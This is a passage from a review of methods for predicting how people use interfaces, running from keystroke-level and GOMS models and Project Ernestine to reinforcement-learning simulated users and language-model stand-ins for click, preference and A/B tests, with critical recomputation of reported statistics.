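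Card, Moran and Newell tested the model on 28 experienced users, who did 14 tasks with text editors, drawing programs and system commands. Across 32 combinations of task and system, the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 21% of the average predicted time. A simpler version that counted only keystrokes had more than twice the error. In one task, users replaced a five-letter word. The model predicted 8.8 seconds with a line-based editor and 6.4 seconds with a mouse-based one, and people took 7.8 and 5.7 seconds. Both predictions were too long, but the predicted difference of 2.4 seconds was close to the real one of 2.1. Errors also partly cancelled over longer stretches of work, and the error for four editing tasks together was 5%.

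The test rather favoured the model. The researchers told participants which method to use and let them practise it. They then discarded attempts that had significant errors or departed from the method, which left 69% of 1,280 observations. They also estimated the length of the mental operator, 1.35 seconds, from the same data they used to test the predictions. Reusing the data seems a minor problem, because any value between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds would have raised the error only to 23%. The discarded attempts matter more, since users of a real product make mistakes and choose their own methods.

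### Project Ernestine

The keystroke-level model adds up the times of individual actions, so it overestimates how long a task takes when people do several things at once. It belongs to the GOMS family, named for goals, operators, methods and the selection rules for choosing between methods. *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) used CPM-GOMS, a version that allows actions to overlap, and tested it on a purchase that a telephone company was considering.

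NYNEX, the parent company of New England Telephone, was considering replacing the workstations of the operators whom customers reached by dialling 0. These operators connected collect calls, calling-card calls and other calls that needed help, and recorded who should pay. By a rough estimate, each second cut from the average call would save the company $3 million a year. The existing workstation displayed codes on a slow text screen. The proposed one had a graphical display, a connection four times as fast and a keyboard that grouped the most commonly used keys together. It removed at least one keystroke from most calls.

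A simple calculation credited the new workstation with saving 0.28 seconds a call for each keystroke removed and another 0.88 seconds for displaying a full screen faster. Gray and colleagues weighted each type of call by how often it occurred and put the saving at 4.1 seconds a call, or 18.6%, which would have been worth $12.2 million a year. The 4.1-second figure looks too high, because even the type of call that lost four keystrokes would save only 2.0 seconds by this method. The unweighted estimate, a saving of 5.2%, does fit the inputs, and either estimate gave NYNEX reason to expect a faster workstation.

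Gray and colleagues built their models while the company's field trial was running, without using its data or watching anyone work at the new workstation. They scripted typical calls, had people place them to experienced operators at the existing workstation, and filmed the operators. They then charted everything that took time in one filmed call of each type, including speech, keystrokes and system delays. They also charted steps that a camera could not record, using durations from earlier research, such as 50 milliseconds for a simple mental step and 290 milliseconds for reading a code. To model the new workstation, they kept the conversation the same and substituted the manufacturer's procedures and response times, along with estimated times for reaching the rearranged keys. This produced two models, one for each workstation, for each of 15 types of call.

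The method then finds the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long the call takes. Suppose a customer needs six seconds to read out a card number, and the operator needs one second to move a hand to the next key. The operator can move while the customer is reading, so a faster hand movement doesn't shorten the call. Ignoring such overlaps can cause large errors. For one filmed call that lasted 13 seconds, adding up the steps in sequence gave 17.85 seconds.

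For the trial, the company replaced 12 of about 50 workstations in one office. Twenty-four volunteers used the new ones for four months. The researchers matched each volunteer with an operator of similar speed and schedule who stayed on the old workstation and did not know about the comparison. All 48 operators had at least two years' experience, and the two groups' average times had differed by only 0.09 seconds before the trial. The operators handled real customers' calls. The researchers drew one call in ten from the company's records, for a total of 78,240, and used 72,390 in the main analysis (the abstract gives 72,450).

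Operators on the new workstation were slower in every month. They improved during the first month but not reliably after that, so Gray and colleagues used the last three months to compare expert performance. With call types weighted by frequency, calls on the new workstation took 0.65 seconds (3.4%) longer. The models had predicted a difference of 0.63 seconds (about 3%). The new workstation would have cost almost $2 million more a year to operate, and NYNEX decided not to buy it.

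This is strong evidence that the models got the direction and rough size of the difference right, but the agreement to within 0.02 seconds is partly luck, because the trial could not measure the difference that precisely. Before weighting, the difference was 1.05 seconds, and the statistics in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 2.1 seconds.

The models were also much less accurate for individual types of call. For the existing workstation, their predictions ranged from 63% too long to 49% too short, and eight of the 15 were off by more than 20%. The main reason was that a single filmed call could be a poor example of its type. In one, the customer talked so much that the call lasted almost twice as long as usual. Because both models in a pair used the same conversation, this kind of error mostly cancelled out when the workstations were compared. The models correctly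 predicted which workstation would be faster for 12 of the 15 types.

The charts also showed why the new workstation was slower. On the existing one, conversation took up an average of 64% of the critical path, system delays 16%, keying 6% and reading 5%. Most of the keying happened while somebody was talking, so improving the keyboard could save little time. In a calling-card call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes near the start, but this saved no time because they had overlapped with the greeting and the customer's reply. It also added one keystroke near the end, which made the call longer because the operator had nothing else to wait for at that point.

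The new keyboard caused a similar problem. Operators ended a call by pressing a release key. On the old keyboard this key was at the far left, so the left hand could move towards it while the right hand was still typing. The new keyboard put it on the right, near the other keys, so the right hand had to finish typing before it could move there.

The biggest cause was the new display. It filled the whole screen faster than the old one, but its first line appeared 0.57 seconds later, and the operator needed that line to choose a greeting. This delay at the start of every call accounts for nearly all of the predicted 0.63 seconds, so the other changes roughly cancelled out.

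Gray and colleagues report that the result was so unexpected that people tended to blame the trial until the models were used to explain it. The models also suggested that practice had stopped helping because operators could already find a key before the customer finished speaking, so finding it faster did not shorten the call. Researchers could also use the models to estimate the value of designs that had not been built. An automatic recorded greeting, for example, would save an estimated 0.39 seconds or so a call, or about $1.2 million a year.

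### Users trained under human limits

GOMS requires the analyst to know in advance how people will do the task. This was easy when the analyst was modelling telephone operators, because each scripted call usually had only one correct procedure. But someone typing on a phone can choose whether to watch the keys or the text, correct a mistake at once or carry on, and accept a suggested word or finish typing it.

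A simulated user can learn a strategy through practice, using reinforcement learning. The researcher specifies what the simulated user can perceive, which actions it can take and what earns a reward. These specifications must include human limits, because an agent with perfect eyesight and perfectly steady fingers would not need to behave like a person. Researchers call this combination of learning and human limits computational rationality.

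Shi, Zhu and colleagues applied the approach to touchscreen typing in 2024 with CRTypist. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) extended it to mistakes, and Li and Feit (2026) added word suggestions in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*. In their model, WSTypist, the use of suggestions depends on how the typist processes spelling, on personal preference and on whether a suggestion seems likely to save effort.

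Li and Feit compared WSTypist with people on typing speed, error rate, how typists check their text and how they use suggestions. They report that it reproduces human typing both with and without suggestions. Checking several measures matters because a model could match people's speed while almost never looking at the suggestions, which would make it useless for designing them. Li and Feit also simulate how typists would adapt to alternative designs. These predictions are more useful to a designer, but they need their own comparison with people, because a model that fits how people type now could still be wrong about how they would change.

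Biomechanical users include a simulated body. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) describes two ways to use such a body. Inverse simulation starts from a recording of a real person's movement and calculates the forces on muscles and joints. Forward simulation starts from muscle signals, which reinforcement learning can supply, and predicts the movement, so researchers can apply it to a product before anyone has tried it.

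*SIM2VR* (2024) cites earlier evidence that simulated users' movements can resemble human ones. One simulated arm reached for targets in mid-air with timing that followed Fitts's law, and another study used an arm model to predict how tired real people became while pointing. But researchers had to rebuild each application inside a physics simulator, so the simulated users were not using quite the same software as people. Small differences between the two versions can add up. For example, a slightly different grip on a virtual hammer can change which target the player hits, which then changes the next movement.

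*SIM2VR* removes much of this problem by connecting the simulated body to the virtual reality application itself. The agent receives the image a headset would show, reduced to 120 by 80 pixels, and information about the position and movement of its joints. It sends signals to its muscles, the simulated arm moves a virtual controller, and the application responds as it would to a person.

The main test used a game in which players hit targets with a hammer within one second of their appearing. The agent had a right arm with 32 muscles and learned from this reward:

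$$r=10S+2.5\,v_hC_c+C_d+0.1\,C_e$$

$S$ is the game score. $C_c$ penalises hits that are too slow, in the game version that requires a minimum speed, and the hammer's speed $v_h$ scales this penalty. $C_d$ penalises distance from the targets, and $C_e$ penalises effort, using a model of muscle fatigue. The researchers trained the agent only at medium difficulty, then tested it at easy and hard levels too. They also varied target height.

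*SIM2VR* compared a simulated player with 18 people playing the same game, 16 of them students or staff at one Finnish university. The paper reports that the simulation could predict differences in performance, physical strain and strategy. This supports using it to compare versions of a similar game, but is weaker evidence of how a particular player would move, which the researchers did not try to predict. The simulated player had a single body size and could not move its head, so the researchers kept the targets within a small area.

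A second demonstration shows how much a simulated user's behaviour can depend on one assumption. The researchers trained three agents to play the first ten seconds of a game in which players cut flying boxes with swords. The agents differed only in how heavily the reward penalised effort. The agent with the highest penalty kept its arms down and flicked its wrists, while the one with the lowest swung its arms widely and sometimes took up implausible postures. The researchers suggested that the first result might be a reason to change the paths of the boxes so that players have to move more. But they chose the penalty that produced this result, so a designer should check whether real players also move so little before changing the game.

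Several later projects try to make biomechanical users easier to build. *Increasing Interaction Fidelity* (2025) describes muscle-level training as still highly complex, which limits the models' realism and how many researchers use them. It tests improvements such as starting with easier tasks and blocking some actions during training. *MyoInteract* (2026) is a framework for setting up new biomechanical tasks quickly. Faster training would let teams test more designs, but it doesn't guarantee greater fidelity, because an agent that learns to score higher could become less like an ordinary player.

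### How far the predictions can be trusted

The main advantage of these models is that a team can trace a prediction to the assumptions behind it. In Project Ernestine, anyone who doubted the result could measure how quickly the first line appeared on the new screen. They could also calculate the effect of fixing the delay. For one type of call, matching the old workstation's speed would have reduced the new one's disadvantage from 4.3% to 1.4%. Researchers have no comparable number to check when a language-model agent browses a website.

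Reinforcement learning weakens this advantage somewhat. Researchers specify the reward and the physical limits, but the agent learns its strategy in training, and they cannot work out that strategy from the specification alone. To learn which assumption caused a behaviour, they usually have to change the assumption and train the agent again, as they did with the penalty for effort.

The older models also apply only to a certain range of skill. New users are slower than the predictions for experts, and people who repeat exactly the same task become faster. Card, Moran and Newell had one experienced user make the same edit 1,100 times. The keystroke-level model, which describes an expert doing varied work, was within 2% of her total time on her first error-free attempt, but by attempt 527 she needed only 35% of the predicted thinking time.

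An analyst cannot safely take the duration of a mental operator from one model and use it in another, because these durations do not measure one fixed thing in the mind. The standard mental operator lasts 1.35 seconds in the original keystroke-level model and 1.2 seconds in Kieras's guide. In a more detailed model by Card, Moran and Newell, which divides thinking into more steps, a mental operator lasts 0.62 seconds.

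Project Ernestine was a good test of the modelling method but only a weak test of parameter values borrowed from earlier experiments. It borrowed its times for reading and simple mental steps, but those steps made up little of the critical path and were mostly the same for both workstations. The durations that mattered most came from the company's own operators and customers, or from the manufacturer.

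Another problem is representing people whose bodies or minds differ from those the model's parameters describe. *SIM2VR* suggests that simulated users could eventually represent people with different physical and cognitive abilities, without the risks of testing vulnerable participants. To do this credibly, researchers would need measurements from those people. Changing the length of a simulated arm, for instance, would not capture how someone with a tremor has learned to use a touchscreen.

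A team with an existing product can reduce these risks by first checking a model's predictions against human performance on the current design, where data are easy to collect. Gray and colleagues concluded that they might have done better to collect such data before writing their scripts. Their models underestimated total call time by about 4% on both workstations, and the researchers suggest that future analysts could correct for this error if other studies also find it. A model that passes this test may still be wrong about the next design, but a team has little reason to rely on one that fails.

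Even a well-calibrated keystroke-level or GOMS model assumes that the user already knows what to do. It can estimate how much time a person loses by opening the wrong menu and going back, but not whether a first-time visitor will misunderstand the menu's label and open it.

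## Predicting clicks and design preferences

First-click tests can show whether people would open the wrong menu, which a keystroke-level model cannot predict. A language model might stand in for the participants, since it has learned from a large amount of text what the words on a page usually mean. Kuric and colleagues tested this by rerunning first-click tests from twelve organisations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, did the same with 29 preference tests.

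It is unclear how much a wrong prediction of first clicks would distort a team's estimate of task completion. In *Performance-Based Usability Testing*, Bailey, Wolfson and colleagues (2009) found that people completed a task 87% of the time after a correct first click and 46% of the time after a wrong one. MeasuringU's *How important is the first choice users make when navigating a website?* reports a much smaller gap across five studies, 78% against 70%. Suppose a simulation predicts that 90% of users will click the right link, but only half of real users do. By Bailey and colleagues' figures, the team would expect 83% of people to finish the task, when only 67% would. By MeasuringU's figures, it would expect 77%, when 74% would.

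First-click tests are also quick and easy to run with people. Participants only need to click on a still image, which Sauro and Lewis consider a reasonable approximation of real clicking in *How to Analyze Click Test Metrics in Stand-Alone Studies*. Bailey and colleagues fitted more than 100 first-click tasks into an hour, compared with 10 to 15 ordinary tasks. A simulation therefore has to be fairly accurate to be worth using instead.

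### How the researchers reran the tests

The tests came from customers of UXtweak, an online research platform. In the click study, 3,431 people had done 45 tasks, such as buying a product or finding information. Nine of the twelve tests used desktop websites, two used mobile apps and one used diagrams. In the preference study, 2,073 people had made 78 choices between designs, which included whole screens, layouts, notifications, illustrations and wordings.

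The researchers gave the model a persona prompt, then took it through each test in the order people had followed, from the welcome message to the final questions. For a click task, the model received the screenshot and a written list of clickable areas, called hotspots. Each entry gave an element's label, type and location, such as the "Sign in" menu item in the upper right. The researchers added the list because the models could not give accurate screen coordinates in early trials. The list included every element a participant had clicked, plus others that stood out about as much.

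The list made the task easier by including every place that people had clicked, but it may also have turned a visual task into a verbal one. *Through Their Eyes* (2026) compared people's clicks on a film recommendation page with those of a small vision-language model. People clicked most in the upper left. The model came closest to this pattern when given the screenshot and did worse when given the page as text. Kuric and colleagues supplied both the picture and the list in every condition, so their results cannot show how much the list affected the model's choices.

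The baseline setup gave GPT-4.1 a mega-persona, a prompt that describes a whole group. It included the group's distribution of age, gender, education and personality, along with what participants had reported about their relevant knowledge and habits. Where a test lacked such information, the researchers used figures for the general population. GPT-4.1 predicted how many people would click each hotspot. In the preference study, it answered for 20 people at a time because longer outputs contained more errors.

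### How well the baseline matched people

The researchers expected this setup to do best. It gave these results:

| Measure | Clicks | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with significantly different distributions | 53% | 44% |
| Tasks with the same top choice | 71% | 53% |
| Average Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Average entropy, people | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Average entropy, simulation | 0.43 | 0.93 |

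The click simulation was much better than chance at finding the most popular target, since people clicked an average of nine different hotspots per task. The preference simulation may not have been much better than chance. Its votes went to an average of 2.6 designs per task, so most tasks probably offered two or three, and random guessing would pick the winner between a third and half of the time. With 78 tasks, the simulation's 53% result has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

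The preference simulation looks slightly better than the click simulation in the first row of the table, but this could be due to sample size. The click tests averaged 286 participants and the preference tests only 71, so a chi-square test would miss more real differences in preferences.

Neither study reports a human ceiling, but it can be roughly estimated. If all the tests were of average size, two groups of people with the same habits would typically be about 0.10 apart in Jensen-Shannon distance for clicks, and 0.06 to 0.09 apart for preferences. The simulated clicks, at 0.48, were therefore much further from the human results than a second group of people would have been. The simulated preferences, at 0.17, were also further away, but by a much smaller margin.

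The ceiling for matching the top choice depends on how close the vote is. If 72% of all users prefer one of two designs, two groups of 71 people will almost always agree on the winner. If only 55% prefer it, the groups will agree about 68% of the time. Close votes seem to be common in judgements of design. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to judge 600 pairs of mobile screens, and two designers agreed on the better screen only 62% of the time. Agreement was 72% for forms but near 55% for login and camera screens.

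Some of the mismatches in the preference study were therefore probably near ties, where choosing the less popular design would do little harm. In others, the simulation may have reversed a clear human preference. Kuric and colleagues published only aggregated results to protect their customers' data, so readers cannot tell how many mismatches were of each kind.

### Too little variety in clicks, too much in preferences

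In most click tasks, GPT-4.1 assigned the vast majority of clicks to one hotspot and scattered the rest over a few others. On average, it used about five hotspots, while people used nine. Kuric and colleagues speculate that the model treated each task as a question with a correct answer. Consistent with this, when a follow-up question asked whether participants had noticed an essential piece of information, the simulated answers leaned towards yes, as though that were the correct response. Answers about attitudes did not show this effect.

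In preference tests, which have no correct answer, GPT-4.1 usually made the opposite mistake and divided the votes too evenly. The simulated votes had an entropy of 0.93 and the human votes 0.86, which for two designs would mean splits of about 65 to 35 and 72 to 28. Kuric and colleagues suggest that language models tend to respond positively to everything, which would give unpopular designs too many votes. In a few tasks, however, every simulated vote went to one design when people were evenly divided.

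The form of the request probably matters too. When the researchers simulated participants one at a time, each with an individual persona, variety collapsed in both studies, with entropy falling to 0.02 for clicks and 0.28 for preferences. The same model, shown the same designs, produced slightly too much variety when it estimated a group's votes and far too little when it answered as individuals. The variety in a mega-persona's results is only the model's estimate of how a crowd would divide, so it can be too high or too low.

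### How a designer would be misled

The winning hotspot was always related in meaning to the task, but it was not always the correct one or the one that most people chose. The simulated results look equally convincing whether it is correct or wrong. A designer who saw nearly every simulated user choose the correct link would have no reason to change the page, while one who saw them choose a wrong link might spend time fixing a problem that people don't have.

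The simulation also left out many human mistakes. Some people confused labels that sounded similar. Others clicked banners and headings at the top of the page because they expected them to be links, or tried the contact page when nothing else seemed to fit. GPT-4.1 gave these places few or no clicks, even when they were people's second or third most common choice, and sometimes even when they were the most common. A designer who relied on the simulation would miss confusing labels and banners that people mistake for links.

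Other simulated clicks went to places that people hardly used. In one case, some of GPT-4.1's simulated users clicked the search box, although most people had found the answer through the menus. In another, some clicked social media buttons to look elsewhere for information about the site they were already on. People's actual second choice often received as few simulated clicks as these places did, so a designer could not easily tell them apart.

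Kuric and colleagues write that the simulated and human clicks rarely led to identical conclusions. This is probably their most important finding for designers, because it concerns what a team would do with the results. However, the researchers judged this themselves, and they don't describe any step to conceal which results were simulated. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the organisations' pages are confidential.

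On questions about qualities such as ease and confidence, the most common simulated answer was always the highest or second-highest rating. People's ratings were often favourable too, but they varied much more between questions. Nearly everyone found some tasks easy, while opinions on others were split or mostly negative. The share of people giving the top score had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across questions, compared with 9 points in the simulation. Designers usually want to know which part of a product is worst, but the simulated ratings would make every part look about equally good.

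Average entropy did not reveal this problem, because it did not differ significantly between the simulated answers to multiple-choice and rating questions (0.76) and the human ones (0.72). But the simulated answers had about the same spread on every question, while the human answers were nearly unanimous on some and widely spread on others.

The written answers contained errors that only someone who knew the page would notice. One task mentioned a family making plans, and some simulated participants then praised the page as "family-friendly", although nothing on it was aimed at families. Others complained about the loading speed of a still image, or described scanning to the bottom of a page when the relevant content was at the top. People answered optional questions only if they had a point to make, but GPT-4.1 answered every time, so a team counting comments would find far too many.

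In the preference tests, simulated participants often praised a feature that all the designs shared, such as a clearly visible button, which gives a designer no reason to choose one design over another. People more often discussed what differed, such as whether an element was on the left or right. Simulated participants did not say that they disliked every option, and they accepted unfamiliar wording that people complained about. Their reasons differed from people's even in tasks where their choices matched, so correctly predicting the winning design does not show that the explanation is correct.

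A simulation can mislead a team even when it predicts the right winner, if it makes the vote look closer than it is. If the real vote is 80 to 20 and the simulated one is 55 to 45, the team may conclude that users have no strong preference and choose its own favourite. Kuric and colleagues warn that this could strengthen designers' existing biases and make them less interested in collecting data.

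### Changing the model, the settings and the personas

The researchers repeated the tests several times, changing one part of the baseline setup each time. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable words, and a lower value leaves fewer words to choose from.

| Setup | Click tasks that differed from people | Click entropy | Preference tasks that differed from people | Preference entropy |
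|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53% | 0.43 | 44% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 44% | 0.54 | 38% | No significant change |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.2 | 53% | 0.45 | 41% | 0.94 |
| Top-p lowered from 1 to 0.2 | 62% | 0.45 | 38% | 0.94 |
| One persona at a time | 96% | 0.02 | 91% | 0.28 |
| No persona details | 53% | 0.45 | 46% | Almost identical |

Only the switch to individual personas significantly changed the number of tasks on which simulated and human results differed, and it made the match much worse. This matters to buyers of simulation tools because prompting a hundred separate personas sounds more like a real study than using one prompt to simulate a hundred people.

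Removing the persona details made almost no difference, even though the baseline prompts drew on the real participants' backgrounds and personalities. A team usually has less information than this about its users, so an invented biography probably won't improve predictions of where people click.

The sampling tests are less informative because the main problem with the clicks was too little variety, and the researchers only tried settings that reduce randomness. They did not go above a temperature of 1 because earlier work had found that higher temperatures add little diversity and make text less coherent. Randomness in word choice may also have little effect on a mega-persona's results, because the model writes out the vote counts itself.

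Switching to GPT-5.2 was the only change that brought the variety of clicks clearly closer to that of people. With reasoning turned on, entropy rose from 0.43 to 0.54, which closed more than half of the gap to the human value of 0.61. Kuric and colleagues write that entropy was still significantly lower than for people, but the difference reported in their appendix (z = −1.63) is not significant at the usual 5% level. However, the added variety mostly did not match where people clicked. The average distance from the human clicks fell only from 0.48 to 0.45, and the model was no better at finding the top choice. Turning reasoning off made no significant difference to the clicks.

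In the preference tests, GPT-5.2 matched the human winner in 51 tasks (65%), compared with 41 (53%) for GPT-4.1. The increase was not statistically significant. A chi-square test like those in the paper gives a p-value of about 0.14, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven if the two models were equally good.

That test assumes the two models did separate sets of tasks, but both did the same 78. A paired test, which uses only the tasks where one model matched people and the other did not, could be more sensitive. The ten-task gain would be significant if there were no more than 20 such tasks. So the improvement may be real, and if it is, it is large enough to matter. Even so, a team relying on GPT-5.2 would have picked a different winner than people did in about a third of the tasks.

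Kuric and colleagues are too quick to conclude that changing the model, the sampling or the persona details has no effect. They predicted this result in advance and count each non-significant result as support. But with 78 tasks, their test could reliably detect only changes of about 22 percentage points or more in how often the top choice matched. An equivalence test would have shown which smaller effects they could rule out.

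They also apply a looser standard to results that count against the newer model. In the click study, they report that GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice and rating questions, where the share of differing distributions rose from 45% to 62% and the share of matching top answers fell from 50% to 38%. Neither change was significant at the 5% level. By the standard they applied to the rise to 65% for preferences, these changes are not good evidence of decline.

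### Are the faults inherent to language models?

Like other critics, the two papers attribute the failure of these simulations to the nature of language models, which learn from text and have no experience of using a page. Kuric and colleagues therefore advise scepticism about future versions too, though they allow that a future model might overcome the limitations if its developers explicitly addressed them.

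All three researchers work for UXtweak, which sells tools for research with human participants and supplied the data. Both papers declare no competing interests, which seems wrong because simulated users could replace some of the firm's business. This is a reason to be more careful with their broader claims, such as that synthetic participants are "particularly untenable", but not to reject the measurements. The researchers published their click-test prompts, used tests from real companies and chose the setup they expected to work best.

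They ran each setup only once, but three earlier runs of the baseline had differed little, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the main results. However, repeating one prompt doesn't test whether different wording would change the results. The order of the designs might also matter, and the preference paper's description of its procedure doesn't mention varying it.

Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *PerceptUI* that the order of two designs can strongly affect which one a model chooses. They gave models 300 pairs of designs for which a live test had already established the winner. GPT-5 chose correctly 90% of the time when the winner was the second image, but only 34% of the time when it was the first. The same bias appeared in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was right in both orders for only 26% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.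 The models judged one pair at a time, so the bias may differ when a model estimates the votes of a group.

These results support Kuric and colleagues, who tested only OpenAI's models but predicted that other companies' models would have similar problems. Two studies of related abilities also support this prediction. *UIGaze* (Song, Lee and Seo, 2026) found that nine vision-language models predicted where people look on a screen moderately well, but did worse for the first moments of viewing than for longer periods. *AUV-Bench* (2026) compared 12 models with professional designers. The models agreed moderately with the designers' overall scores for how attractive a page was, but the best one fully diagnosed what was wrong with a page only 24.7% of the time.

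A weakness that many current models share could still come from how companies train them. Bougie and colleagues at Woven by Toyota fine-tuned an open Qwen model on people's answers to questions about interfaces, together with explanations of why each person might have chosen that answer. On the pairs from live tests, the fine-tuned model was right in both orders 44% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-5. When predicting individual people's ratings of websites on a nine-point scale, its average error was 0.88 points, compared with 1.22 for GPT-5.5. The model is still far from reliable, but these results show that training on human responses can reduce the errors.

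Kuric and colleagues object that such training requires human data. This objection is fair if the data must come from the product being tested, but weaker if a developer can train a model once on other products' tests and then apply it to new ones. Bougie and colleagues report that their model can handle new questions and new personas, which is encouraging, but a new kind of product would be a harder test.

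Word associations are a plausible explanation for the clicks, since the winning hotspot was always related in meaning to the task, but Kuric and colleagues did not test this directly. They could have reworded tasks to avoid the labels on the page, or compared results with and without the written list of hotspots. The evidence for this explanation would be much stronger if rewording the tasks changed the winning hotspot but not people's clicks.

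They also argue that a closer statistical match would not solve the problem, because the model would still not understand the real world. Whether this matters depends on what the team needs. Decision agreement is enough for choosing between two finished designs. But to redesign a page, a team needs to know what confused people, and a model that predicts clicks correctly could still give the wrong reasons for them.

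Kuric and colleagues "firmly conclude" that models which fail at a single click cannot predict more complex behaviour. Their data do not establish this, though it is a reasonable expectation. On a live website, a wrong click leads to a new page, where a simulated user can notice the mistake and go back, so it may correct its errors or compound them. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either study with later models. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the figures for both models come from systems that are no longer current.

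## Simulated shoppers and A/B tests

Shoppers on a live website can recover from a wrong click, so a simulation of shopping has to cover whole visits. Lu, Hsu and colleagues built AGENT A/B to do this. Its language-model agents shop on two working versions of a site, and the system compares what they do.

### How AGENT A/B runs a test

The team supplies both versions of the site, the number of agents, a target mix of ages, genders and incomes, an example persona and the kind of shopping task to study. To write each new persona, the system picks an existing one as a style guide and draws an age, gender and income range from the target mix. It then prompts the language model to describe a different person with those traits. The new persona joins the pool and can serve as a style guide for later ones. One persona is Marcus, a 35-year-old freelance graphic designer in Austin who reads reviews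 carefully and hesitates over big expenses. Each agent also has a task, such as finding a smart speaker under $40 with strong reviews.

The system assigns each agent to the existing design (control) or the new one (treatment). It checks that the two groups have similar personas and repeats the split if they don't.

Each agent then shops in its own browser, in a loop like SimGym's but without screenshots. A script reduces the page to a structured list of products, prices, ratings and filters, leaving out advertisements and banners. Given this list, the model chooses one of five actions: search, click a product, click a filter, buy or stop. A session ends when the agent buys something, stops, gets stuck or reaches 20 actions. In the Amazon study, the agents came from UXAgent, the usability-testing system.

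The system logs every page state and action, along with any reason the model wrote. It then totals purchases, spending and actions for each version and can break them down by persona. Running 1,000 agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $2,925. Lu, Hsu and colleagues compare this with $100,000 for 1,000 paid participants in a user study, but companies don't pay the visitors in an A/B test, so the relevant savings are in time and traffic.

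### Agents and customers on Amazon

The case study compared two versions of the filter panel to the left of Amazon's search results. The existing panel listed every filter, while the new one hid those that an algorithm rated less than 80% similar to the search query. Five hundred agents used each panel. Amazon ran the same comparison on about two million customers, split evenly between the panels. The figures below are averages per session with the existing panel.

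| | Customers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 |
| Product clicks | 6.96 | 1.87 |
| Filter clicks | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 |

Lu, Hsu and colleagues report that customers explored more and agents headed more directly for their goal, which fits these numbers. But the numbers don't fit their claims that the two groups had "comparable purchase rates" and used filters similarly. The agents made 30% more purchases per session, a gap far too large to be sampling error, and clicked filters 76% more often. Filters, the feature being tested, accounted for about 10% of the agents' actions and 2% of the customers'. The agents may have used filters more because the script strips the page down to little besides products and filters, which makes the filters stand out more than they do to a person.

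Even the customers' purchase rate looks high. Only 14% of the Amazon sessions that Lu, Huang and colleagues collected ended in a purchase. AGENT A/B's customers may have bought several things per session, or its researchers may have counted only visits with a clear intention to buy, but they don't say whether either is true. Ordinary traffic includes many visits without that intention. In the Shopify stores studied by Li and colleagues, 59% of visitors left immediately, and the figures for each type of visitor imply that visitors put something in the cart in only about 8.5% of all visits.

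### Recomputing the main result

The main finding was that agents bought more with the reduced panel, making 414 purchases against 403 (the text gives 404). Lu, Hsu and colleagues report a chi-square of 5.51 and a p-value of 0.03. In their table, average purchases and stops add up to exactly 1 per session, so each agent bought once or not at all. If the panel made no difference, each version would be expected to have 408.5 buyers and 91.5 non-buyers. Every observed count is 5.5 away from that:

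$$\chi^2=2\times\frac{5.5^2}{408.5}+2\times\frac{5.5^2}{91.5}=0.81$$

The p-value is about 0.37, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 7.0. The reported figures are also inconsistent with each other, because a chi-square of 5.51 would give a p-value of 0.02.

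A different unit of analysis could explain the discrepancy, but the appendix doesn't describe one, and a chart there counts agents who completed a purchase. The new panel would look slightly worse if measured by purchases per action, at 12.5% against 13.3%. With the same purchase rates, the difference would have become significant at about 2,400 agents per version, but it would still show only that the panel affects the agents.

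The paper says that the effect went in the same direction as in the human experiment, but it gives no customer figures for the new panel, so readers cannot check the direction or compare the size of the effect. They also cannot check its claim that differences between age and gender groups matched.

Even with the figures, one match in direction would prove little. A coin flip has a 50% chance of picking the better design, and always choosing the new design does better than that if new designs usually win. The agents' preference was also unstable. Judging by its margin of error, a rerun with new agents would reverse it roughly one time in four. Five correct predictions out of five would be more persuasive, since the chance of getting all five right by coin flip is only 3%.

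### Predicting the next action

Lu, Huang and colleagues tested models on individual steps instead of totals. They gave the models a shopper's session so far and asked them to predict the next click, typed entry or exit.

When prompted, DeepSeek-R1 reached 11.86% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 4.25% before fine-tuning on click logs and 16.67% afterwards. The logs did not record why people acted, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent a reason for each action and added these reasons to the training data. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only slightly, to 17.26%, but raised a smaller Llama model's accuracy from 9.31% to 15.77%.

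Fine-tuning also improved predictions of which sessions would end in a purchase. These were measured by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the real purchases and raises few false alarms. DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted model, scored 20%, while fine-tuned Qwen scored 27%, or 34% with the invented reasons. If the test sessions contained the same share of purchases as the full dataset, predicting a purchase every time would score about 24%, which is higher than DeepSeek-R1's score.

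In *OPERA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected shoppers' own reasons for their actions. For four weeks, a browser extension recorded participants' normal shopping on Amazon and occasionally asked them to explain an action. The OPeRA dataset contains 692 sessions from 51 people, with 28,904 actions and 604 explanations. It also includes survey answers about each person's background, personality and shopping habits, so researchers can test whether a model predicts a particular shopper's behavior.

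OPeRA covers a rather narrow kind of shopping. Participants had to be frequent Amazon customers who planned to buy something soon, and the researchers discarded sessions with fewer than five actions. A simulator trained on these data would have few examples of the brief visits that are common in Shopify's traffic. The researchers also removed scrolling, which made up two thirds of all actions, from the filtered version they used to test models. They did not record completed purchases, so they inferred them from clicks on buttons such as "buy now". Someone who clicked "buy now" but gave up at the checkout would therefore count as a buyer.

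### Why exact matching can understate a simulator

Suppose that shoppers in the same situation choose among five products with probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. A perfect simulator would choose each product equally often as people do, but would match a particular shopper's choice only 22.5% of the time:

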